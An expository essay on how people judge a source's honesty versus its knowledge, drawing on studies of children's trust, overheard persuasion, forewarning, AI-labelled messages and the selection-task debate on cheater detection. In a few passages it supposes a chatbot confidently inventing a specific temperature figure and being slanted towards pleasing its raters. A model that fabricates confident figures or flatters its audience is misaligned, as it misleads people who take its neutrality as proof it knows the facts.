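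The difference between bias and dishonesty matters most when a source changes its mind. Mimikama's *Almost as unbelievable as fake news* describes a further study by Wallace, unpublished at the time, in which a change of position made a biased but honest source more credible, but not a dishonest one. The augmentation principle would predict this if people apply it only to speakers they consider honest. An honest partisan who switches sides has probably seen strong evidence, whereas a liar may have switched because the other side offered more.

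A chatbot can be slanted in a similar way without anyone intending it. If its training text contains a hundred pages by manufacturers for every page by someone with a cold basement, its answers may lean towards the manufacturers. The participants could discount Roger's advice because they knew about his old job, but the shopper doesn't know what the chatbot learned from. She has no particular reason to suspect a slant, and wouldn't know which way to correct for it.

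### When character counts as evidence of ability

Adults do mix the two judgements in other settings. *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2019) reports six studies, with 1,567 participants in total, in which people readily used information about someone's morality to judge that person's knowledge, skills and abilities. They judged people as less competent for committing hypothetical transgressions, cheating on laboratory tasks and acting selfishly. Yet people also tend to believe that morality and competence are independent. The participants apparently didn't follow that belief when judging others, so asking the shopper whether she keeps the two judgements apart wouldn't settle whether she does.

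Some of this may be sensible, since a person who cheats on a test may be doing so because he can't pass it. But the studies concern people who have behaved badly, so they don't show that a source that has merely done nothing wrong, such as a chatbot with no visible motive, gains a reputation for ability.

Some surveys find that people's ratings of character and competence rise together, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that people merge the two judgements. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *When does competence matter*, point out that most such studies are done within an organisation or society whose members already presume good things about one another. A hospital patient, for example, may presume that his surgeon is both skilled and decent because he trusts the hospital to hire such people. His two ratings would then agree even if neither influenced the other. Zheng and colleagues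 therefore varied character and competence independently in controlled experiments.

Effort probably matters too, since people often settle for a general impression to save themselves trouble. The experiments on the lawyer and on Roger offered close to ideal conditions for keeping the judgements apart, because they gave participants one specific reason for suspicion and then asked about each quality in turn. Nobody prompts a shopper skimming an answer on her phone to judge each quality separately.

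### Children who choose between kindness and knowledge

Researchers have compared the two judgements most directly in young children, usually by having two people give conflicting names for an unfamiliar object and asking the child which is right. Sperber and colleagues summarise how the necessary skills develop. Infants of 16 months notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate and also prefer benevolent ones.

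Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, tested children aged three to five in three studies. Three-year-olds already preferred information from a benevolent person to information from a malevolent one. Children did not understand until age four that a statement was false when it came from someone described to them as a liar. At around four, they also began to recognise a lie when told only that the speaker intended to deceive them, and they kept improving at this through their fifth and sixth years. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that these are three distinct abilities, so even the benevolence check seems to have separate parts.

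Three-year-olds do much worse when they have only one informant. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes an experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which a child had to find a sticker under one of two bowls after a woman pointed to one of them. The researchers told the child that the woman was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if the child guessed wrong. She always pointed to the empty bowl. The children saw where the sticker had been after each round, but after ten rounds the youngest still hadn't learned to choose the other bowl. In similar games, three-year-olds also keep trusting people who are simply mistaken.

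Mascaro and Morin doubt that the children lack the self-control to resist a confident adult, because three-year-olds reject a statement that contradicts what they can see. They think young children expect communication to be honest. Whichever explanation is right, choosing the better of two informants is much easier than disbelieving a single one, which is relevant when someone consults one chatbot and nobody else.

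Landrum, Mills and Johnston (2013), in *When do children trust the expert?*, tested how children weigh kindness against expertise. *Young children trust kindness over expertise* (Jarrett, 2013) describes the study. In the first part, 48 children aged three to five met male twins, one an expert on eagles and the other on bicycles, who gave conflicting names for obscure objects. Three-year-olds struggled to favour the twin whose expertise fitted the object, while the older children did so to a modest extent.

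The researchers then had each twin act nice or nasty through facial expression, posture and tone of voice. Children now accepted the nicer man's name for the object 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They favoured the relevant expert only if he was also nice. In a final experiment, one man had relevant expertise and the other had none, and the children knew this. They still chose the nice man's answers 62% of the time, and only 65% when he was also the expert.

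A child who rejects a nasty expert may be reasonable, since a man who sneers at her could be trying to trick her. But the children also credited the nice man with knowledge after hearing that he had none, which seems to be stronger evidence that they blurred the two judgements. The blurring was incomplete, because across all three experiments they seemed to find it easier to say that the relevant expert knew than to choose his answer. Some may have recognised who knew more but still chosen the answer of the man they liked.

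In *How do children weigh competence and benevolence when deciding whom to trust?*, Johnston, Mills and Landrum (2015) had 187 children aged three to five choose between an informant who was competent but mean and one who was incompetent but nice. In two experiments, the children learned about competence from the informants' behaviour and accepted both informants' names for new objects equally often. In another, the researchers labelled the informants' competence outright, and the children sided with the competent, mean one.

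So children don't always go by kindness. Individual children's choices were related to how well they could judge competence, but not to how well they could judge benevolence. The task with the twins was harder, since a child had to work out whether an obscure object belonged with eagles or bicycles before she could tell which man was likely to know. A plausible reading of both papers is that children rely on kindness when they find it hard to tell who knows.

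Adults face the same difficulty, since nobody tells them what their informants are like. Ronfard and Lane (2019) note in *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants* that much of this research supplies explicit cues to people's traits, whereas learners can also form their own impressions over repeated encounters. The shopper is forming her own impression of the chatbot, and most of what she can observe is that it is polite.

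Children can make quite fine distinctions about what a person knows. In Koenig and Jaswal's study of 32 three- and four-year-olds, those who remembered which of two people was the expert on dogs preferred her names for new dogs but not for man-made objects. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* describes research in which children were willing to learn from someone who had been wrong before, if she had been unable to see the relevant facts. They had worked out why she was wrong, which they could not have done from an overall impression of her.

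Children also tend to take informative speech as a sign of knowledge. In an experiment reported in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, one character made statements that were true by definition and told the children nothing. Another made informative statements that the children could not check. When the two later disagreed about the names of unfamiliar objects, children preferred the informative character, on some measures by the age of four and on all of them by five. A chatbot that invented a specific operating temperature would also seem knowledgeable by this standard.

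Research on non-human informants fits the idea that children need to be convinced that someone is knowledgeable before they use what that person knows. The University of Louisville's *A matter of trust* reports a 2019 study in which 120 children saw pictures of uncommon fruits, a familiar cartoon character and a woman identified as a fruit expert. When the character and the woman gave conflicting information, three-year-olds believed the character, while four- and five-year-olds believed the woman once they were convinced that she knew more.

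A search engine, unlike a cartoon mouse, has no friendly face. Preschoolers tend to favour an authority such as a teacher over other informants, according to *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, which extends this research to choices between a teacher and the internet. A child who prefers her teacher to a machine may think the teacher knows more, or may simply be fond of her. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the machine's accuracy and friendliness separately, as Johnston and colleagues did with people.

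### A source with no commitments and no audience to please

Eagly and her colleagues' account seems to favour a source like the chatbot. The audience can't infer a knowledge bias if the chatbot has no history in industry or environmental groups, or a reporting bias if it has no crowd to please. That leaves only the facts to explain its message, so people should credit the message to them.

Wood tested something close to this in her thesis. She had 288 female students read two interviews with an invented student, Jim H. In the second, he argued against the reader's own position on whether to restrict pornography on campus. For some readers, the first interview showed him as a firm supporter or a firm opponent of unlimited free speech, which made his later position either predictable or surprising. Other readers learned nothing about his background.

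Readers moved further towards Jim's position when it was surprising than when it was predictable, though the overall effect on opinion was only marginally significant. When it was surprising, they also rated factual evidence as a more important influence on what he said. They thought him less biased but no more sincere, which again suggests that adults can keep the two judgements apart.

Readers thought factual evidence was no more important to the position of the Jim without a background than to the predictable Jim's, and less important than to the surprising Jim's. They considered him more objective than the predictable Jim, but he was not reliably more persuasive. Wood's explanation is that readers could still think of several reasons for his position, but only one for the surprising Jim's. Readers therefore hadn't ruled out bias, even though they knew of none.

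Even the result for the surprising Jim calls for some caution. In the 1978 experiment, students rated the importance of "facts" rather than "factual evidence", and their ratings did not depend on whether the lawyer's speech was expected. Wood suspects that her result was clearer because she changed the wording. If so, a small change in the question can affect whether people go from "he has no reason to be biased" to "the facts must support him".

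Readers who knew nothing about Jim relied slightly more on what he said than on how biased he seemed. Among them, the number of his arguments that a reader remembered predicted her change of opinion a little better than her rating of his bias did. In the other groups, the bias rating was the better predictor. Remembering Jim's arguments did not mean that readers could check them. One version of Jim cited Scandinavian data showing that sex crimes had fallen since pornography was legalised, and the other cited Scandinavian data showing that they had risen. At least one version was wrong, but opinion change did not depend on which one the women read.

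A chatbot could do better than the unknown Jim, because people may more readily believe that a machine has no side. A chatbot trained on users' ratings in a sense has an audience to please, but the shopper may not think of it that way. If she rules out both biases, the account predicts that she will attribute its answer to the facts.

That conclusion is safe only if the chatbot has access to the facts. Wood's definition of knowledge bias allows for a speaker with limited information, but both experiments varied only the speaker's commitments or audience. Neither tested a speaker who had no relevant information but answered confidently anyway. If the shopper reasons by elimination about the figure of 2°C, she will correctly rule out a campaigning past and an audience of environmentalists, then conclude that somebody must have measured the temperature, even if the chatbot had no information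 about it.

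## Whether a message persuades more when no one seems to be persuading

Jim's readers knew of no commitment that might have slanted his view, but they could still imagine one. An eavesdropper can rule out at least one motive, because a speaker who doesn't know she is listening can't be trying to influence her. If people guard mainly against a speaker's self-interest, they should find overheard claims unusually convincing.

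Suppose the shopper, standing behind a shelf, overhears the salesman tell a colleague that the dehumidifier works well in cold rooms. She has more reason to believe him than if he had said it to her directly. She would have less reason to believe him if he were talking to another customer, because he would want that customer to believe him too. Overhearing makes a reporting bias less likely only if the speaker has no reason to mislead the person he is talking to. It doesn't make a knowledge bias less likely, and he could also be wrong about cold rooms.

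This case doesn't fit well with benevolence as Sperber and colleagues define it. The salesman isn't being benevolent towards the shopper, because he doesn't intend to share anything with her, yet his remark is better evidence than his sales pitch. She can treat it as a sign of what he believes, much as the man with two medicines could learn something from a pharmacist's wince.

### Overheard conversations

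Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger (1962) tested the idea in *The Effectiveness of "Overheard" Persuasive Communications*. Stanford students touring a psychology laboratory tried "blind listening", which was presented as a common technique for analysing group behaviour. They listened to graduate students who were supposedly using a nearby room as a lounge. Half of the listeners believed the graduate students knew they were being heard, and the other half believed they didn't.

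In fact, everyone heard a six-minute tape. The speakers called it a misconception that smoking causes lung cancer. They described invented studies in which the link disappeared once researchers controlled for confounding factors, and they suggested that smoking might even do some good by releasing tension. A week later, a different experimenter gave the students a questionnaire during a regular class and said that it came from the National Institutes of Health. It included four questions about smoking and cancer. Students who thought the speakers had been unaware of being overheard had moved significantly further towards the speakers' position.

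The delay and the change of experimenter make it unlikely that the students were just giving the answer they thought somebody wanted. But the groups may have differed in more than suspicion. Eavesdropping is more exciting than listening with the speakers' knowledge, so the students who eavesdropped may have paid closer attention. The experiment also didn't vary how much the speakers seemed to know. The speakers discussed one study after another, which gave the students some reason to think them well informed.

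The students were also wrong to relax, because psychologists had recorded the conversation to change their minds, even though the students thought it wasn't meant for them. Advertisers try something similar when they film two friends discussing a new product, although viewers generally know they are watching an advertisement. Overhearing someone is good evidence that they mean what they say only if they couldn't have arranged to be overheard.

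Even when a listener genuinely overhears a speaker, how much more confident she should become depends on how well the speaker can judge the options. The speaker in the earlier example, who recommends A over B, either reports what they perceive or recommends A because it pays. Suppose the listener at first thinks an honest report only 50% likely, and overhearing the speaker makes her certain of it. If the speaker can tell which option is better 90% of the time, the listener's belief that A is better should rise from 0.63 to 0.90. If the speaker is right only 60% of the time, it should rise from 0.53 to 0.60. If the speaker is guessing, it should stay at 0.50. A listener who became equally confident in all three cases would be wrongly treating the speaker's honesty as evidence that the speaker knows which option is better.

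Brock and Becker (1965), in *Ineffectiveness of "overheard" counterpropaganda*, reported that overhearing a message did not make it more persuasive when it went against the listeners' views. Psychologists usually conclude from this early research that overhearing makes a message more persuasive only when listeners care about the issue and already find the position acceptable. A smoker in Walster and Festinger's experiment, for instance, would have been glad to hear that cigarettes were harmless.

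This limit matches the narrower prediction that follows from Mercier's work, that the lack of a visible motive matters most for claims that don't conflict with what the audience thinks. The shopper would like to hear that the machine will work in her basement, so a source that seems disinterested should have an advantage when it gives the figure of 2°C.

### Suspicion and counter-arguing

An overheard message might be more persuasive for two reasons. A listener who doesn't suspect that anyone wants to influence her may trust the speaker more. She may also think of fewer objections. People who expect a sales pitch often spend it thinking of objections, but someone who happens to overhear a conversation has no particular reason to.

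Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, offer an account of how suspicion starts. They argue that people draw on what they know about the topic, the persuader, and persuasion itself. This third kind, persuasion knowledge, is learned over the years and includes beliefs about which tactics persuaders use and how best to respond. When somebody recognises a tactic, she interprets the persuader's behaviour differently. A shopper takes "There are only two left" as useful information until she realises that the salesman tells everybody this. She may still buy the product because she needs it.

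This model suggests a reason people might be less guarded with a chatbot. The shopper has met dozens of salesmen and knows roughly how they work, but she has had much less practice with chatbots. She also started the conversation, so the answer looks like a response to her question rather than an attempt to persuade her. Even if someone has paid to influence the answer, nothing in the exchange resembles the tactics she has learned to recognise.

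Unlike the overhearing experiments, studies of forewarning make people more aware that somebody wants to persuade them. In *Warning, Distraction, and Resistance to Influence*, Freedman and Sears (1965) had high school students hear a talk on why teenagers should not drive. Some learned the subject ten minutes beforehand, some two minutes, and some only as the talk began. The longer the warning, the less the talk changed their minds, which suggests that they used the time to think of counter-arguments.

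In *Temporal Delay, Type of Forewarning, and Resistance to Influence*, Hass and Grady (1975) compared warning people about a message's topic and the speaker's position with warning them that the speaker intended to persuade them. The warning about topic and position made people more resistant only if they had some time before the message, while the warning about intent worked with or without a delay. Knowing that someone wants to persuade them evidently affects people even when they haven't prepared objections in advance.

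People who are warned that a message is meant to persuade them may think of objections while they listen. In *Effects of Forewarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses and Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1979) played students a message in favour of requiring undergraduates to pass an additional exam to graduate. When students thought the exam might apply to them, those who had been warned were less persuaded, and they listed more counter-arguments and fewer favourable thoughts. The warning made little difference when the proposal wouldn't affect them.

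There is good evidence that a warning can lead people to argue back, but this doesn't show that overhearing a message works by stopping them from arguing. If it worked that way, we might expect it to help unwelcome messages most, since those provoke the most objections, but Brock and Becker found that it did not help them. Listeners might argue with a really unwelcome message however they hear it, which would also explain this finding. Even so, the finding is easier to explain if overhearing mainly reduces suspicion of the speaker and leaves people free to check the message against what they believe.

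The two explanations also lead to different expectations about chatbots. If the shopper merely trusts a chatbot more because it seems to want nothing, she should still notice when its answer contradicts something she knows. If she has stopped looking for objections, she might miss even an obvious contradiction, such as an answer that calls a machine suitable for cold rooms and three lines later recommends keeping it above 15°C.

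### Advice compared with spying

An eavesdropper in the 1962 experiment heard a whole conversation, so it is hard to say how much the lack of a visible motive contributed. In Watson and Morgan's game of advice and spying, from *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, the message is a single number. According to Wu and colleagues, each player has two seconds to look at a picture of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more there are of one colour than the other.

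The researchers also varied the payoffs, using cooperative, competitive, and neutral versions. In the cooperative version, both players earned money if either was right. In the competitive version, only the player with more correct answers earned anything, so a first player could gain by giving bad advice. Competition made first players less honest and second players harder to influence, as the researchers had predicted.

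When the game decided which kind of number second players would see, they moved their guesses 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards spied answers. The difference was statistically significant but small. If the first player's number was 5 higher than the second player's guess, advice would raise the guess by 1.7 and a spied answer would raise it by 1.85.

If both players are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, the second player should move roughly halfway toward the first player's answer. Second players fell short of that by 16 percentage points with advice and by 13 with spied answers, so ruling out a lie removed only about a fifth of the shortfall. The rest must have other causes, such as doubts about the first player's eyesight or a preference for their own guesses, even though only 55% of those guesses had been right.

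Spied answers were also more influential regardless of the payoffs. Fear of deception explains this well in the competitive version, but in the cooperative version the first player had no financial reason to lie. Perhaps some second players suspected deception anyway, or thought that a real answer was a better guide to what the first player had seen than a number given as advice.

The result reversed when second players could choose what to see. Most chose to spy, as someone worried about deception would. The minority who preferred advice were unusually willing to follow the first player, again regardless of the payoffs, so advice was now more influential than spying. People who ask for another player's advice are probably more inclined to trust that player to begin with, so choosing advice needn't make it more convincing. Similarly, if regular users trust a chatbot more than other people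 do, that trust could be why they started using it.

Wu and colleagues had two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, play a harder version of this game. Like people, both gave more weight to spied answers than to advice, and they reacted to the payoffs even more strongly than people did. But when the researchers tested models on 300 sponsored messages from YouTube videos, the models' judgements of the products correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with the predictions of Oktar and colleagues' model. Telling the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives, which resembles a forewarning, improved the match, at best raising GPT-4o's correlation from about zero to 0.31. People, too, may discount a rival's advice in a game that spells out the payoffs but not a cheerful message in the middle of a video.

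### Whether people take an AI to be disinterested

A chatbot benefits from its apparent lack of motive only if people think of it as neutral. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are more objective, secure or trustworthy than people. In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) had 160 people book flights through either a machine agent or a human one. Participants were more willing to give the machine their credit card details, and the difference depended on how strongly they believed in the rule.

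The rule here is partly about motive, because a dishonest travel agent might misuse the card and a booking program has no reason to. But giving someone a card number is different from believing what they say. "Objective" is also ambiguous. People may call a calculator objective because it has no stake in the answer, because it doesn't make mistakes, or both. If the shopper thinks chatbots are objective in both senses, she has already assumed, without noticing, that a source with no motive also knows the answer.

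*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, a study of deferred trust, seems at first to support the idea that neutrality attracts people to AI. In each of 30 situations, 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide. They chose the adult 35% of the time, the chatbot 28% and the peer 25%. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the chatbot.

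But the students never rated how neutral they thought the chatbot was, so we can only guess that its neutrality attracted them. Their choices also suggest that competence mattered more. The chatbot received 73.8% of the choices in the nine situations where it was most popular, which mainly involved factual questions, such as the year someone invented the light bulb. Students preferred people for social and moral questions, such as what to do about a desire for revenge. If they had valued the chatbot chiefly because it had no agenda, we might have expected them to prefer it for the social and moral questions instead, since an adult may well have a reason to steer a young person's private life but has little reason to lie about light bulbs. But they may have thought that only another person could understand revenge.

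The statistical link with distrust is also weak. The researchers trained a model to predict, from the students' background and earlier trust ratings, who would choose the chatbot in three of the situations where it was popular. Given a randomly chosen student who picked the chatbot and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score between 54% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper emphasises average precision, on which the model scored between 0.86 and 0.88, but random guesses also score highly on that measure when most students make the same choice.

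Other research the paper cites suggests that trust in language models often depends on how competent the models seem and how well they seem to reason. So people may turn to a chatbot because they expect it to know the answer, and its apparent neutrality may be at most a secondary reason.

### The same message under a human or an AI label

A better way to measure the effect of the source is to show everyone the same message and change only the label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. A language model wrote arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges should be able to pay student athletes, and 1,601 Americans read them. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed a third group no label.

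The messages shifted readers' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Of the readers who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far readers' views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

Conversations show much the same pattern. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs Even When the AI Is Perceived as Human* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model that argued against it. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI tool and others to a human expert. Confidence in the belief fell by similar amounts in both groups, even though a conspiracy theorist could suspect a human expert of being part of the cover-up. The facts and arguments seem to have mattered more than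 who seemed to be presenting them.

These experiments can't rule out that people see AI as more disinterested than a human. Neither human expert had an obvious reason to mislead anyone, so there was little suspicion for an AI label to remove. A lobbyist whose clients would profit from the policy would have made a better comparison.

Opposite effects could also have cancelled out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers think a human expert is right 90% of the time and reports honestly with a probability of 0.77. By the formula for the speaker who recommends A, the expert's recommendation warrants a belief of 0.75. An AI that they consider perfectly disinterested but right only 75% of the time would warrant the same belief. The AI would gain as much from its neutrality as it lost from doubts about its knowledge. This would be quite a coincidence, especially since readers who saw no label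 were equally persuaded in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment. A simpler explanation is that most readers judged the arguments and gave little thought to the author.

Labels do affect what people think of a message in other settings. Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain for *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Labelling a headline false had about three times as large an effect. Participants seem to have assumed that no human had supervised the writing, and so to have worried about mistakes rather than motives.

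Political arguments can also lose some of their appeal when people learn that a machine wrote them. Palmer and Spirling (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Argue in Convincing Ways About Politics, But Humans Dislike AI Authors*, asked people to compare arguments by a language model with arguments by human writers. The model's arguments did at least as well when the judges didn't know who had written them, but judges who knew preferred the human ones. Together with Gallegos and colleagues' results, this suggests that a label can make people think less of an argument without making it less likely to change their minds. The comparison is loose, though, because Palmer and Spirling asked people to choose between two arguments, which encourages them to consider who wrote each one, while Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions about a policy.

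Another difference between the headlines and the policy messages is that a policy message gives reasons the reader can consider. A headline usually gives none, so the reader has little to go on except the source. "This model works down to 2°C" is more like a headline, so if Altay and Gilardi's result carries over, an AI label should make the shopper slightly more doubtful about the figure. But it may not carry over, because the researchers asked their participants to rate each headline's accuracy, and no one has asked the shopper to do that while she chooses a dehumidifier.

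## Whether the search for cheats overlooks honest mistakes

To check the chatbot's figure, the shopper has to work out what would show it to be wrong. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that people are much better at this when they are looking for a cheat. If so, people may miss honest mistakes even when trying to find them, which would leave them badly protected against a source with no motive to mislead.

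### Four cards and a rule

Most of the evidence comes from a puzzle called the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) gives a standard version. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, G, 7 and 8. The rule is "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other", and the task is to decide which cards you need to turn over to find out whether it is true.

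The answer is the A and the 8. The A breaks the rule if it doesn't have a 7 on its back, and the 8 breaks it if it has an A on its back. The 7 can't break the rule, because the rule allows other letters to have a 7 too. Only about 10% of people choose the right pair. Most choose the A and the 7, or just the A.

People do much better when a police officer has to enforce the rule "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 18". The cards show what two customers are drinking (beer and Coke) and the ages of two others (24 and 16). The correct answer is to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. According to Sperber and Girotto's *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?* (2002), more than half of participants usually solve puzzles of this type.

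Familiarity doesn't explain why people do better with rules about exchange. *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) notes that people do badly with "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice". Yet between 65% and 80% succeed when the rule describes an exchange and breaking it means cheating, even if the exchange is as strange as "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root".

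Their explanation is that people have an evolved mechanism for reasoning about social exchange. In *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, Cosmides and Tooby (2015) define social exchange as providing a benefit on condition that the other person provides one in return. Such exchanges could not have lasted if cheats could keep taking benefits for nothing. On this account, a cheat deliberately takes the benefit without meeting the condition. In *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading*, Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2010) argue that cooperation between unrelated individuals is stable if they can reliably detect one another's intentions.

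The mechanism exists to identify people to avoid in future. Someone who forgets to pay you costs you as much as someone who refuses to, but probably won't exploit you later. So the theory predicts that people will be worse at finding accidental violations than deliberate ones, even when the loss is the same. A theory that people simply learn to protect their own interests wouldn't predict this.

### Cheats, saboteurs and absent-minded volunteers

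Cosmides and colleagues first tested whether the violator has to gain something. Students read about a tribe whose law required anyone going out at night to wear a piece of red volcanic rock on one ankle, and 80% chose the right cards. Only 52% did so when the law applied to staying home at night, and 44% when it applied to taking out the garbage. Most students enjoy going out, so only the first law seemed to restrict a benefit. Department store rules gave a similar result: 72% of participants succeeded when any sale over $30 needed a manager's signature, compared with 48% when blue inventory forms needed one and 32% when blue forms had to go in a metal bin.

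The next experiment varied people's intentions. In the scenario, Dover City pays high taxes for its excellent high school, while the neighbouring town of Hanover has a poor one. Only students who live in Dover City may go to Dover High. Participants imagined supervising four volunteers who assigned students to schools, and chose which students' documents to check for violations of this rule. The right choices were the student assigned to Dover High and the student living in Hanover.

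Some participants read that the volunteers were mothers who had handled their own children's documents and might have cheated, and 68% of these participants chose correctly. Others read that the volunteers were angry with their supervisor and wanted to cause chaos, and 45% chose correctly. When the volunteers were described as helpful but absent-minded elderly ladies, only 27% chose correctly.

The saboteurs and the elderly ladies had nothing to gain from a place at Dover High, so a fourth experiment varied gain, intention and opportunity separately. The volunteers either had children starting high school or had no children at school. Participants learned either that some volunteers intended to break the rule or that they were honest but might have made mistakes. In half the versions, code numbers hid the students' identities, which made it hard for a mother to favour her own child.

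| Could the volunteers gain? | Did some intend to break the rule? | Was cheating easy? | Participants who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 64% |
| No | Yes | Yes | about 51% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 46% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 41% |
| Yes | No | No | 26% |
| No | Yes | No | 26% on average with the next row |
| No | No | Yes | 26% on average with the previous row |
| No | No | No | about 26% |

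Cosmides and colleagues report an average of 46% for the three groups with two of the features present. The figure of about 51% follows from that average if the groups were the same size.

Calling the violations innocent mistakes reduced the success rate from 64% to 41%. This comparison matters most because in both groups a volunteer's child could get a place that the family hadn't paid for, at the same cost to the taxpayers of the better town. In an earlier experiment by Fiddick, people also missed more accidental violations, but that might have been because the violators couldn't obtain the benefit.

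However, the scoring may exaggerate how much people overlook. A mother who cheats will only try to get her child into the better school, but an absent-minded volunteer might also send a child from the better town to the worse school. Although the rule doesn't forbid this, a supervisor looking for mistakes would want to know about it, so she would have to turn over all four cards. She would find every violation, but the experimenters would mark her answer wrong because she chose more than the two required cards.

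The same objection applies to the other features. Saboteurs may misplace children in either direction, and so may a mother who can't tell which documents are her child's. Removing any of the three features also makes it less clear which way the errors will go. We can't tell from the success rates alone whether participants were less alert to honest mistakes or were looking for more kinds of them.

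### Rules about hazards

People are also good at checking safety rules, such as "if you are working with toxic gases, then you must wear a gas mask". Cosmides and colleagues gave another group the law about taking out the garbage, but with a story in which the chore was dangerous and the red rock gave protection. This raised the success rate from 44% to 72%, even though nobody could gain by breaking the law.

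Cosmides and colleagues attribute people's ability to spot broken safety rules to a separate mechanism for detecting people in danger. This mechanism should respond to accidental and deliberate violations alike, since a worker who forgets his mask breathes in as much gas as one who refuses to wear it. They say Fiddick (2004) confirmed this prediction by finding that people easily detected accidental violations of safety rules. They also cite evidence that brain damage can impair reasoning about exchanges while leaving reasoning about hazards intact.

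This is good evidence against the idea that people have one general skill for checking rules about what is allowed. It doesn't solve the problem with the scoring, though, because carelessness about a gas mask is dangerous only when a worker doesn't wear it around gas. Wearing it when there is no gas is merely uncomfortable, so nobody needs to check for that.

### The relevance critique

Sperber, Cara and Girotto think the selection task reveals how people understand the puzzle rather than how they reason. They argue that people choose the cards that intuitively seem relevant. Information is more relevant the more they would learn from it and the less effort it takes to process. The rule about A and 7 is about nothing in particular, so it mainly brings to mind cards with an A and a 7, and people turn those over. A rule about underage drinking brings to mind a teenager with a beer, who is the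 case to look for.

If they are right, people should also succeed at puzzles that involve no cheating or rules of conduct, as long as the story draws attention to the case that would break the rule. In one of their puzzles, a journalist visits a principality with no unemployment benefits, whose prince claims that "if a person is of working age, then this person has a job". The four cards describe a person aged 32, a person aged 79, a person with a job and a person without one. The prince is in effect denying that there is unemployment. 70% of participants correctly checked the 32-year-old and the person without a job. When the prince instead said that people over 65 have no job, only 25% chose the right cards.

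Every version of another puzzle used the rule that any card with a 6 on the front has an E on the back. In one version, a machine had been wrongly printing an A behind some of the 6s, and a Mr Bianchi repaired it and assured everyone that it now worked. In this version, 57% of participants succeeded. Only 5% did when Mr Bianchi was guessing at a pattern in the letters and the story didn't describe what an exception would look like. In each of two intermediate versions, 38% succeeded.

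The same approach can make an easy puzzle hard. Sperber and Girotto describe an experiment about a rule that travel agency clients going to East Africa had to be immunised against cholera. When the rule was in force, 62% of participants chose the cards that could reveal a violation. When the rule had lapsed and participants had to check whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, only 15% chose those cards, while 71% chose the cards that could reveal someone who had obeyed.

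Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, also object that telling people to look for cheats turns the puzzle into a sorting exercise. Anyone who knows that a cheat takes a benefit without meeting the condition can pick the card that shows the benefit taken and the card that shows the condition unmet. In their version, Paolo keeps a card for everything he orders online. When participants looked for orders that he had paid for but not received, which he filed under "Risk of cheating", 68% chose correctly. When they looked for food that wasn't Italian, 91% did.

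Sperber and Girotto also told participants about farmers exchanging potatoes for corn. Some participants had to look for cheats, and they most often chose the pair of cards that could reveal one (33% in one version and 43% in another). Others had to look for completed exchanges, and they most often chose the pair that could reveal an exchange (33% and 53%). At most 10% of this second group chose the pair that could reveal a cheat. So people don't seem to look for cheats automatically whenever they recognise an exchange. Sperber and Girotto conclude that a mechanism for detecting cheats may exist but that the selection task can't show whether it does.

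### The reply

In 2000 Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby replied that when two mental mechanisms could handle a problem, the more specialised one should take over. If so, a mechanism for detecting cheats would override the general process of understanding the puzzle. Sperber and Girotto answered that people must understand a written puzzle before they can recognise that it involves cheating, and by then their sense of what is relevant has already suggested which cards to choose.

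The 2010 experiments are a better reply. They largely avoid the objection about sorting because every participant had to look for violations of the rule, although the stories did say whether to expect cheating. Cosmides and colleagues point out that all eight groups in the fourth experiment had the same rule, so differences in how people understood it could hardly explain the results. They add that relevance should have been greatest when mothers were trying to cheat despite the code numbers, since a violation would have shown that the precautions were failing. Yet only 46% of participants in that group succeeded.

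However, a rule's relevance can change even when the rule stays the same. Mr Bianchi's rule never changed, yet success ranged from 5% to 57% depending on the story. The argument about the code numbers is stronger, but it relies on Cosmides and colleagues' judgement of what participants would find relevant. A critic could say that participants expected the code numbers to work and so saw little point in looking for violations. Without a measure of relevance that doesn't depend on which cards people choose, either side can explain that result afterwards.

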